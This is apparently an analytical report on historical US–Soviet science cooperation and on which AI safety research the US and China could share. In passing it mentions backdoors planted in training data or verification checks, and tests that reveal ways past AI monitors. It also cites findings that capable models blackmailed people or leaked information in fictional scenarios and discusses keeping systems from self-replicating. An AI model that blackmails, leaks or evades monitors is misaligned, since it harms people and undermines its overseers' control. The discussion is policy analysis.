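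An American would direct the institute, and a Soviet would chair its council. Under the draft charter, a decision needed the support of three-quarters of the founders, or nine of the twelve. Seven founders came from the West and Japan and five from the Soviet bloc, so each side had a veto. In practice the council nearly always worked by consensus.

The Soviets wanted the institute in Vienna, but the Americans preferred London or Paris because the academics they hoped to recruit ranked Vienna very low. Austria's neutrality counted in its favor, as did its government's offer of cheap premises at Laxenburg, near Vienna, and exemptions from taxes and customs. France would have matched the exemptions only through a formal agreement between governments, which the United States and West Germany refused to sign while East Germany was a party.

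The founders ruled out military and strategic topics early on. The council was nervous even about civilian diplomacy, and in 1974 it rejected a summer exercise on deep-sea mining because governments were negotiating over the law of the sea. The first director, Howard Raiffa, chose long-range projects because he believed governments would interfere with them less. He also kept a group working on mathematical methods to fall back on if they did interfere. The limits on topics loosened as members gained confidence and the Cold War ended, and twenty years later the council readily supported research on climate and population negotiations.

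#### Spying and the loss of American money

IIASA did no confidential research, and Raiffa kept no secret files and never locked his office. The director did the hiring, which made it harder for governments to place agents, though at first Raiffa had to choose Soviet staff from lists that Moscow drew up. He suspected that some of his staff worked for intelligence services and tolerated this, which dismayed American officials. McDonald thinks the suspected Soviet and eastern European agents were mostly watching their compatriots.

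In 1981 a British magazine accused Arkady Belozerov, the institute's Soviet secretary, of spying on North Sea oil exploration. Belozerov denied it, resigned immediately and went home. Anthony De Luca-Baratta, who suggests copying the institute for AI safety in *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* (The National Interest), writes that espionage never became a major problem there. But some people told McDonald that the classified record fully justified the later American withdrawal, while others called it an embarrassment to American intelligence. Whichever view is right, the accusation alone made the institute harder to defend in Washington.

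President Ronald Reagan's administration preferred isolating the Soviet Union to cooperating with it. The National Science Foundation, whose international budget the administration had halved, dropped IIASA from its plans for 1982, citing other priorities, poor research and a lack of Soviet reciprocity. Congress restored the money. The administration cut it again for 1983, this time also citing national security, and Reagan's science adviser mentioned martial law in Poland as well. The US National Academy of Sciences, which held the American membership, then withdrew from IIASA.

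Because the American member was an academy, another academy could replace it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences joined on January 1, 1983, and raised $1.15 million in its first year, 57% of the American dues. The Soviet side paid $1.92 million. Soviet leaders had also decided to withdraw, but Jermen Gvishiani, the council's chairman and Kosygin's son-in-law, organized a lobbying campaign that won over Yuri Andropov, who would soon lead the country.

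The institute survived but was weaker. Britain's Royal Society left and never rejoined. By 1987 the American side was paying about half of what it owed, most eastern European members had cut their hard-currency payments to match, and the council adjusted the dues to reflect this. When the US government resumed funding individual projects, each approval took 14 or 15 months, partly because of security reviews. The White House resumed its support for IIASA in 1989, when it wanted research on climate change and no longer saw a security problem. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis* dates the return of full government funding to 1992.

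McDonald is probably right that a purely American-Soviet institute would have been much less likely to survive those years. But IIASA is weak evidence that joint research improves relations between governments. McDonald, who worked there and judges it a success, found little sign that what its scientists learned about each other systematically reached policymakers.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The nuclear safety devices the United States shared with the Soviet Union were permissive action links, locks that open only with the right code. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe. That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, gave a public speech describing American safeguards against accidental and unauthorized use, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt its own.

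The Soviets could learn what the locks did and roughly how they worked. The United States kept secret the codes, the detailed circuits and how the locks fitted into warheads. Those details might have revealed how to defeat a lock or how American engineers built their weapons.

The United States made this decision alone. It had already paid for the research, and the Soviets would pay for any locks they built. There was no joint programme for a later crisis to break up. But American officials could not inspect Soviet warheads to see whether the Soviets had adopted the idea. In 1971 the two governments promised to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use, again without inspections. Sharing the idea still made sense, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want firm control over their warheads.

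### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1988 the superpowers went much further and let each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at a secret test site. The measurements arose from a dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons (the equivalent of 150,000 tons of TNT). Both countries said they would respect the limit, but neither had ratified the treaty. The Reagan administration rejected it over verification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

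Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, compares three ways to measure the size, or yield, of an explosion:

| Method | What inspectors measure | Where they measure it | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiochemical | Products of the nuclear reactions | At the test site | The weapon's design and performance |
| Hydrodynamic | Speed of the shock wave in nearby rock | In a hole close to the bomb | The layout of the site, and some design details if the instruments record too much |
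| Seismic | Vibrations in the ground | Up to thousands of kilometres away | Little about the weapon |

Negotiators generally left radiochemical methods out because they revealed too much. The United States wanted the hydrodynamic method, in which inspectors lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave destroys the cable from the bottom up, and instruments measure the wave's speed by timing how fast the cable shortens. In a simplified model that Lamb sets out, the wave's speed close to the explosion is roughly proportional to the square root of the yield, so doubling the yield makes the wave about 40% faster at the same distance. Inspectors also need to know the properties of the local rock, because they affect how the wave travels.

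The Soviet Union preferred seismic measurement, which kept foreigners away from its test site. American officials said that readings from outside the country were accurate only to within a factor of two, 95% of the time, so a 150-kiloton test could look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. But a 300-kiloton test would have only one chance in 40 of appearing legal, and the chance of two such tests both appearing legal would be one in 1,600. Lamb reports that proper data about the Soviet site could cut the uncertainty to a factor of 1.3, or roughly 115 to 195 kilotons for a 150-kiloton test. Earlier American administrations had considered even the less precise readings good enough, so some critics suspected that Washington was using verification as an excuse to avoid tighter limits on testing.

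#### The experiment of 1988

In May 1988 the two governments signed an agreement for the Joint Verification Experiment, with one explosion in each country and both methods in use. The first took place in Nevada on August 17 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on September 14. The Nevada test cost $25 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. Each country covered its visitors' expenses, but the Americans also had to pay for drilling, because their method needed a perfectly straight hole and the Soviets said they could not drill one. Wade (2004), in *Interview with Troy Ernest Wade II, June 16, 2004*, recalls expecting the Soviets to refuse when the Americans offered to drill it, but they agreed. The US Department of Energy, where Wade ran the weapons programme, flew in a rig and spent about $12 million on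 the job.

A 105-page agreement set out what each side could see. In Nevada, the Americans could not enter the fenced Soviet trailer camp without an invitation, and guards could use deadly force to protect the cables leading to the bomb. An earlier treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions had included a cleverer safeguard, though the two countries never used it. The visitors would bring two sets of measuring equipment, and the hosts could take them apart and choose which set the visitors used. This would have made it risky to hide an extra sensor. People designing ways to verify claims about AI could borrow the idea.

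The two sides also exchanged rock cores from their test sites and data on five past tests each. In July Soviet inspectors found that three Americans had packed crates at Semipalatinsk with tools, wire and samples of soil and rock that they had collected without authorization. American officials called it a misunderstanding and kept the three from returning, and the experiment went ahead. Wade recalled that both delegations included intelligence officers. The Americans had known very little about Soviet weapons scientists and learned a good deal just by meeting them, and Wade remembered concluding that "we ought to worry more."

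The experiment did not settle which method was better. On the day of the second test, the White House declared that the American method had proved effective and unintrusive and that the Soviets should accept it (Reagan Library, 1988). The treaty's final rules included both methods, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and ratification followed on December 11, 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* traces all later cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories to these tests. Wade thought the personal contacts made it easier for American scientists to help secure the Soviet weapons complex after the USSR collapsed.

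The weapons race continued throughout. The United States set off six other nuclear explosions while Soviet technicians were working in Nevada. It tested another weapon there 13 days after the joint explosion, while two Soviet scientists were still on the site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Test Held in Nevada Desert*.

### The exchanges that people forget

Successful exchanges tend to be easier to find than failed ones, because their participants write histories and hold anniversaries. McDonald wrote about his own institute, and Wade about an experiment he had helped to arrange. If many similar attempts failed, we can infer little from a few successes about how likely the next attempt is to work.

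Some joint programs did fail. The US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint meetings with its Soviet counterpart in 1980, after Moscow sent the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov into internal exile. In December 1981 Reagan responded to martial law in Poland by refusing to renew agreements on science and technology, energy and space. The space agreement, which had led to the docking of an American and a Soviet spacecraft in 1975, lapsed in 1982. Neither decision had much to do with the quality of the research. IIASA faced the same pressure at the same time, and private donors and Gvishiani's connections did a lot to help it survive.

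The successful cases also began at favourable moments. Sabin and Chumakov met during the thaw after Stalin's death, IIASA opened during the détente of the early 1970s, and the Joint Verification Experiment followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power. These cases are reasonable evidence that cooperation can start when relations are improving. Only IIASA had to get through a long period of worsening relations, and it nearly lost both superpowers. The information about nuclear locks came out in the year of the Cuban missile crisis, but sharing it required no joint work.

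Officials had also restricted IIASA's topics, allowing forests and energy but not weapons, so its record is weak evidence of how joint work on a decisive technology would have fared. A fairer count would include every exchange that officials considered, even those they refused. It might add successes as well as failures, since some useful cooperation may still be secret or may have been too dull to attract attention.

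From 1994, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on protecting nuclear material and verifying arms control. The exchange ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The committee's allegations went far beyond the joint projects, but they made such contacts very hard to defend in Washington.

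## Which AI safety research can be shared without helping a rival

American officials could explain how a nuclear lock worked without revealing how to build a warhead. AI safety research can't always be separated so easily from knowledge that would help a rival. A method that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product, and a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may contain hints about how to build one.

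The usual safeguards for international research do little to distinguish safe topics from risky ones. Bucknall and colleagues report that universities ask researchers to check foreign partners against sanctions lists, look for military links and consult the US list of export-controlled goods, while governments screen foreign investments. Few of these checks address the specific features of a given technology, so Bucknall and colleagues asked what could go wrong with particular kinds of AI safety research.

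### Four ways that joint research can backfire

Joint safety research may advance AI capabilities everywhere. Safety and capability often rise together, and a safety result can let a developer release a system it would otherwise have held back. A country that wants these gains for itself won't want to share the research. If the new capability is dangerous enough, the country may have reason not to do the research even on its own.

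Joint research may also help one rival more than the other. A joint programme can be unattractive to the leader, which could lose part of its lead through the results themselves or through the knowledge and computing power it gives its partner to do the work.

Some projects could expose secrets that have little to do with AI. For example, researchers estimating how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure may need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would share with a rival.

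Finally, a partner could use the project to do harm. It might plant a backdoor (a hidden way into a system or around its controls) or use shared computers for something else.

A country that publishes its safety research already risks advancing capabilities at home and abroad. The risks of sabotage and accidental exposure come mainly from working side by side. A joint fund adds little to what a rival can learn from a result that researchers would have published anyway.

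### How the four areas compare

Bucknall and colleagues applied these risks to four areas in which cooperation has begun or has prominent supporters. Protocols are agreed procedures and good practice, and infrastructure means the shared software and computers that researchers use. The ratings are theirs:

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances a rival's capabilities | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
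|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They conclude that verification and protocols are easier places to cooperate than evaluation and infrastructure, though they don't rule out the harder two.

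#### Verification

Verification research is relatively safe to share because it checks what someone has already claimed. Checking a developer's statement that it trained a model on a particular dataset is verification, whereas finding out what data it used is evaluation. If both sides know the claim in advance, checking it should teach a rival little and do nothing to improve the model.

The Open Skies Treaty worked in a similar way. Its members let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The host country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying its own.

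AI verification could cover the computing power used in a training run, the results of an audit, or whether an image came from an AI system. It also includes mathematical proofs that a system meets a specification. These proofs are an exception to the low capability rating because they might reveal properties of a model that its developers didn't know about.

Checks on hardware are more likely to expose sensitive information. Designing one may require detailed knowledge of a rival's chips, and an inspector who comes to count the chips in a data centre will also see how the building is guarded. Some proposed devices would avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on the chip's design.

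A partner could also help design a check and secretly leave itself a way to pass while cheating. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. This should work better for software than for chips, which are harder for outsiders to inspect. The "minimal to moderate" rating may correctly describe how likely such a backdoor is, but one would do unusual damage, because a government might hold back its own AI development after relying on a false result.

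The methods are also immature. Checks on computing power are at an early stage, and proof methods don't yet work on language models. Rivals would therefore do research together for some time before they had a reliable tool.

#### Protocols

Protocols get the lowest ratings because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident and what a report should contain, or on how a developer should decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. They could also set standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, as long as nobody had to reveal weaknesses in their own security.

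The main danger is political, because countries and companies use standards bodies to promote their own interests. World Trade Organization members are supposed to use international standards in place of domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues write that Chinese actors have used this rule to justify imposing standards on foreign companies in China after pushing those same standards through an international body. They consider such cases exceptions and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

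Protocols are low-risk partly because they create little new knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of the four areas, and a ranking by risk alone will favour work that achieves less. A common definition of an incident would make it easier for countries to compare their records, but it wouldn't make any model safer by itself.

#### Infrastructure

The risk of sharing infrastructure depends on the type. Sharing general software for running tests, such as Britain's *Inspect* or Singapore's *Moonshot*, reveals little. A shared computing cluster would be riskier because a partner could use it to develop a harmful system, although sharing the cluster would make such a project harder to hide. Bucknall and colleagues also see the cluster as a place to test verification methods, which would give each side some reason to trust the experiments run there.

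They say joint tests of the systems that monitor AI models don't seem to carry the same risks as joint tests of the models themselves. That looks optimistic, because a test that finds a way past a monitor also shows an attacker how to do it.

#### Judgement without measurement

The ratings are Bucknall and colleagues' informed opinions rather than measurements, and "minimal" and "moderate" do not correspond to any amount. They say that their lists of risks and areas are incomplete, and that they did not try to identify the best areas definitively. They also don't weigh the risks against one another, so a small chance of catastrophic sabotage can get the same rating as a fair chance of a minor leak.

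None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution as an affiliation, and Chinese officials might rate some of the risks differently. They could well worry more than the table suggests about chip-level checks that American engineers helped design.

### What studies of spillover measure

Some measurements bear on the risk of advancing capabilities, though less directly than they first appear to. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether popular tests of AI safety measure anything separate from general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score captured about 71% of the variation in the results of those tests. They then correlated the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and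 −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Expert science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
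| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| RMS calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 0.20 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability tests was about 0.68. Several of the "safety" tests in the table are therefore as strongly correlated with capability as capability tests are with each other. For most of these, the computing power used to train a model predicted its safety score about as well as capability did. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to pass off progress in capability as progress in safety.

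A joint fund that paid researchers to raise scores on MT-Bench or GPQA would mostly be paying for more capable AI. Paying them to reduce flattery would be different, since the more capable models in this sample flattered more. Ren and colleagues warn that intuition is a poor guide to which safety tests track general capability, and recommend that the creators of new tests report how closely scores correlate with it.

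However, these figures only show whether more capable models get better safety scores. A government deciding what to share needs to know whether a safety method makes a model more capable, and how much a rival that lacked the method would gain. A correlation doesn't settle either point, whether it is strong or weak. For example, a method that stopped models from flattering users might still improve a rival's products.

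How closely a safety measure tracks capability can depend on what is being compared. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), has a 0.96 correlation with accuracy across language models. Yet Ren and colleagues accept that it may isolate calibration well when used to compare techniques on one model. They also cite earlier methods that made models markedly harder to attack without necessarily making them more capable, so some safety research probably has very little spillover into capabilities.

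#### Later results

More recent studies mostly confirm that the answer depends on the test. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. It measured capability by ranking on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had treated as a test of alignment. If the same ranking can be used to measure both, a grant committee will struggle to fund alignment without funding capability.

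*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of the tests, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether their actions were unsafe. When the score gave equal weight to accuracy on safe and unsafe records, its correlation with a standard knowledge test was 0.71. When the score counted only the safe records that a model recognized as safe, the correlation fell to 0.16. Whether a test appears to measure capability can therefore depend on how researchers score it.

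A government shouldn't base a decision about sharing on a correlation from a handful of models, because the correlation can change as more are tested. The 0.16 correlation came from 20 models, but it was 0.85 among the first nine. Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, but this link weakened when they tested about 40 models.

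Safety is also not a single property that a fund can improve. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalyzed data from *Safetywashing* and compared nine safety tests that were only weakly correlated with capability. Many were also only weakly correlated with one another, except for three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards).

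A better way to measure the gain in capability would be to apply the safety method to one of two copies of a model and compare what they can do. Working out a rival's gain would be harder, because it would also require knowing what methods the rival already has. A joint fund could require grantees to compare the two copies, at modest cost, using models that are already public.

### Alignment by the same four risks

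The Venice plan centres on alignment research, which Bucknall and colleagues did not rate. Their four risks apply to it reasonably well, but the results are rougher because the measurements cover only training methods, and only indirectly.

Research on training methods has the most obvious spillover into capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. People prefer competent answers, so the method improves the model's performance as well as its behaviour. Bucknall and colleagues use it as their example of a safety technique with both effects. Research on supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, usually called "scalable oversight", has a similar problem. Ren and colleagues found that people were increasingly using the term for work on improving models'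 mathematics.

Sharing training methods would help a follower more than a leader, because the leader probably has good ones already. The details are also commercial secrets, and a partner who contributed training data could hide examples in it that teach a model to misbehave in rare circumstances. General training methods therefore look worse on all four risks than anything in the table except perhaps a shared computing cluster. Narrower methods, such as training a model to resist jailbreaks, should be easier to share because they address problems that greater capability doesn't reliably solve, though attackers could study the methods too.

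Interpretability research examines the calculations inside a model to explain its behaviour. Its spillover is hard to predict, since a tool that shows why a model makes a mistake may help a developer correct it. The risk of exposing secrets depends almost entirely on which model is studied. Outsiders would need access to the weights or internal calculations of a company's unreleased system to study it this way. But anyone can study an open model, and the best open models are only some months behind the leaders. American and Chinese researchers could do serious joint work on open models without either side giving access to a private system. However, once a method for detecting deception is published, a hostile developer also knows what to train its model to evade.

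Theoretical work, such as proving when a weaker supervisor can trust a stronger system, doesn't require access to anyone's model. It is also hard to sabotage with a false proof because other mathematicians can check it. Bucknall and colleagues think that work on the theory of evaluation is unlikely to reveal much about current systems because it is such basic research. A deep theoretical result could still help everyone build more capable AI, but publishing it would give it to both rivals at once. A bigger concern is that theory may not produce usable methods in time.

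Judged by these risks, theory is the easiest kind of alignment research to share, followed by interpretability on open models, while general training methods are the hardest. This order is awkward for supporters of a joint fund, because training methods change models' behavior directly, while theory and interpretability make a model safer only when somebody turns the findings into something a developer can use.

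### Sharing the methods, questions and results of tests

Evaluation is hard to rate as a single area because rivals could share their test methods, test questions, or results, and each carries different risks.

#### Methods

Most testing methods are fairly harmless to share. Rivals can agree on how many times to repeat a test, how to score it and how to report uncertainty without revealing anything about their own models. R-Judge shows how useful that could be. About 53% of its records are unsafe, and its main score gives no direct credit for recognizing a safe one. A program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models tested by Wang and colleagues. These independent researchers found this using the test's official code and ordinary paid access to models.

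The sensitive methods are those that get the best possible performance out of a model. Testers need them because a model that fails a dangerous task on the first try might succeed with better instructions. But the same methods improve the model for everyone else. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

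#### Questions

Test questions are riskier to share than most methods. If they end up in a model's training data, the model can score well because it has already seen them. Questions about weapons or hacking may contain specialist knowledge. Even when they don't, anyone trying to build a dangerous capability can use a good test of it to measure their progress.

Rivals can still share test questions on less sensitive subjects. Bucknall and colleagues suggest testing whether models produce false or biased content, and point out that testing in many languages needs experts from many countries. SciSafeEval shows that Chinese and American researchers have already shared questions on more sensitive subjects, including toxic compounds and viruses.

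For more sensitive questions, early experiments suggest that testers can run a model in a secure environment that keeps the test data private. One country could then test another's model without handing over its questions, and the test might reveal only a score. Each side would have to trust the environment, so this kind of evaluation depends on progress in verification.

#### Results

A result's sensitivity depends on which AI model it concerns and how much detail it includes. A rival can test a released model for itself, so a report on one reveals little. A report on an unreleased model shows how far its developer has got, which is how a safety warning can speed up a rival in the theoretical model described earlier. Detailed results may also include a successful attack on the AI model or the dangerous answer it gave.

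Joint testing can reveal all three at once, and it may also give the partner access to the model and the testing system. Bucknall and colleagues think a partner is unlikely to be able to abuse this access completely undetected. That makes sabotage somewhat less worrying, but detection can't protect a secret the partner has already read.

### A discovery that went to one government

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and worked with it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding the names of the affected algorithms, their methods, and the exact dates of the discoveries.

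The government had spoken first, on December 2, when ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three American cybersecurity bodies, said that the companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain got the news from its American partner through classified channels. A British official confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA, the American intelligence agency that breaks foreign codes and helps protect government systems. There is no public sign that anyone gave the details to China.

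Anthropic had been much more open a few months earlier. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company was doing similar research in both cases, so the most likely reason it became less open is that the later findings concerned cryptography that people still rely on.

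Secrecy may now extend to the research itself. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, an early December Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed sources as saying that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was considering security clearances for people doing sensitive work of this kind and a rule giving it the first look at significant findings. It was unclear whether these would become formal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions.

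Others think the secrecy is doing harm. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that people are panicking because they lack solid information, and that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. He also thinks that telling AI companies to stop the research is unwise and won't work. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly note that America's rivals have laboratories too. If Chinese researchers can find the same weaknesses, secrecy gains time but doesn't remove the danger.

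The companies did share the remedy, urging everyone to move faster to new cryptographic standards that rest on different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. Those standards are public, so Chinese organizations can use them too. In this case the companies could tell a rival how to protect itself without telling it what was wrong, but that won't be true of every dangerous finding.

Cryptography is an extreme case, because anyone who knows of a weakness in a cipher can exploit it, and governments have been secretive about ciphers for far longer than about AI. A finding that a model flatters its users is unlikely to go to an intelligence agency first. Still, the episode suggests that a promise to share all test results would fail as soon as a test revealed a similarly exploitable weakness. Partners in a joint programme would need to agree beforehand which results each could withhold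 and what kind of warning it would still have to give the other. The episode also complicates the argument that theory is the safest research to share, since these weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics.

### National security and the danger of a rival's unsafe system

Some critics argue that cooperating with a rival on AI poses unacceptable risks to national security, whatever the topic. American officials describe their country's technological lead as a form of protection in its own right. ONCD, NSA, and CISA call it "essential to the security of our digital infrastructure". On that view, anything that narrows the lead makes the country less safe, even if it is safety research.

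The best argument that sharing safety research helps a rival is probably that it could make the rival's AI systems more reliable. A military commander won't want to use an AI system that ignores orders or behaves unpredictably, and alignment research could correct both faults. The rival would then have a more usable weapon, even if the research hadn't raised its model's score on any capability test. Measurements of spillover would miss this, even if they were better than those available now.

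Supporters of sharing reply that a rival's unsafe system is itself a threat. An AI system that got out of control in either China or the United States could harm people in the other country. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a technique that reliably makes a system less likely to copy and improve itself without human approval. A country could gain by giving its rival such a technique, as long as doing so lowered the risk to the world and revealed no sensitive information. The United States accepted similar reasoning when it told the Soviet Union about nuclear locks.

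The case for sharing holds for harms that neither government wants, such as loss of control, accidents, and terrorists using a model to make a weapon. It does not cover deliberate use by the rival state. A perfectly aligned Chinese military system would do what the Chinese military wanted. Washington might consider that worse than a system that often failed, and Beijing could have the same concern about an American system.

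The objection that sharing helps a rival is strongest for general training methods, techniques for getting the most out of a model, sensitive test questions and detailed results from unreleased systems. It is much weaker for common incident reports, better statistics for public tests, and theory that researchers would publish anyway. The case for sharing is strongest for safeguards against terrorists and methods of keeping a system under human control.

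Both arguments apply to some control methods, because a system that stays under its operators' control is safer for the world and more useful to its owner. A government's decision to share these methods therefore depends largely on which danger it fears most. If it thinks that loss of control is likely and would be disastrous everywhere, it should accept giving its rival some help to reduce that risk. If it thinks the main danger is a rival that uses AI successfully, it will refuse. Measuring spillover cannot settle which of these views is right.

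Even where the reply succeeds, it may not justify joint research. The United States can publish a control method that it wants China to adopt, without sharing a laboratory or giving China access to American systems. But a country is unlikely to trust a verification method that its rival designed alone, so the case for working together is strongest in verification, provided the two sides can keep chip designs and data-centre security out of the project.

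## Research and scientific assessments with American and Chinese participants

Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most common foreign partner on AI safety papers, and stayed ahead through 2022, the last year with complete data. But a large majority of American safety papers have no foreign author.

### Counting joint papers

The figures come from a database run by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University. A joint paper counts towards every foreign country where one of its authors works. If an American writes with a Chinese and a British colleague, the paper counts once for China and once for Britain. The database classifies authors by where they work, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American.

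The Emerging Technology Observatory defines safety research loosely in *Still a drop in the bucket*. It trained a machine-learning model to find articles on AI safety, security and related concerns, and the model sometimes includes papers that don't belong. The analysis covers only articles with English titles and abstracts. Many of the papers probably have little to do with keeping frontier models under control.

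The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* counts 11,829 papers with American authors and 6,772 with Chinese authors from 2019 to 2024. An earlier count found American authors on 30% of about 45,000 papers from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 13,500. Because the field is growing fast, the later period should have produced more American papers, so the drop probably reflects a change in the observatory's method rather than an American decline.

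Those totals are for each country separately. The best recent figures for joint work cover AI as a whole. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* examined papers at NeurIPS, the field's leading conference. In 2024, 134 of 4,497 papers (3.0%) had authors from institutions in both countries, and in 2025, 141 of 5,290 did (2.7%). WIRED fairly describes the share as about constant.

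China isn't American researchers' top partner in every neighbouring field. In research on bias in AI systems, *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 389 papers with American authors. Of these, 29 also have British authors, 17 Canadian, 14 German and 13 (about 3%) Chinese.

Raw counts of joint papers can make the United States and China look closer than they are. The National's *Chart of the week* (2025) reports that Americans and Chinese wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries. But the two largest producers of research would have many joint papers even if scientists chose their partners at random. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, allowed for this by comparing real partnerships and citations with random ones. They found that the two countries had long been moving apart and had become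 separate poles.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications. They date the peak of international collaboration to 2017–2021 and call the years since 2022 "strategic bifurcation". The data behind China's first place in safety research therefore end just as the wider split began.

A joint paper usually shows that people in two countries worked together and agreed to publish, but not who funded the work or whether a developer used the result. Counts of joint papers give a long project between two laboratories the same weight as a paper by one student who moved from Beijing to Boston and listed both universities. They also omit research that companies keep private, which may matter most for frontier models.

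Papers that American and Chinese AI researchers write together seem to have more impact than those they write separately. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* reaches that conclusion from data on more than 350,000 AI scientists. Part of the reason may be that the best researchers attract foreign partners most easily, not that collaboration improves their papers.

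### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared account of advanced AI's capabilities and risks. The resulting International AI Safety Report summarizes existing research. The British government commissions the report, according to the IISD, a sustainable-development institute. Britain's AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat.

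Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February, with a writing team of more than 30. Twenty-nine countries, including China, each nominated someone to an advisory panel, as did the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The United States had backed the first edition but did not nominate anyone for the second.

Outside specialists read the early drafts. A panel of senior scientists, companies and civil society organizations then comments on a combined draft, and the writers make changes "where appropriate". Yoshua Bengio, as chair, has final responsibility. Panel members give only technical advice, and no government has to approve the text. A single country therefore can't block a finding the way China blocked the Taiwanese vegetable centre from joining the crop research network. The drawback is that no government has committed itself to the findings.

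The report also avoids some disputes by recommending no policies. The second edition narrows the subject to risks from the most capable systems, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage.

The American withdrawal had less effect than it might have, because scientists and companies don't need their government's permission to take part. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon helped write the second edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. China's government did take part, and nominated a panel member. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University served as senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. The writers could read what Chinese developers had published, but no company from mainland China was among the 18 industry reviewers.

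The report's main product is an agreed summary. Its second edition also uses new forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, but the project has no laboratory or research fund.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities. Singapore's government brought scientists together to draw up the first version in April 2025, two months after an AI summit in Paris exposed disagreements about safety. Euronews (2025) reported that people from 11 countries attended, including the United States and China, as did representatives of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who contributed, said Paris had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

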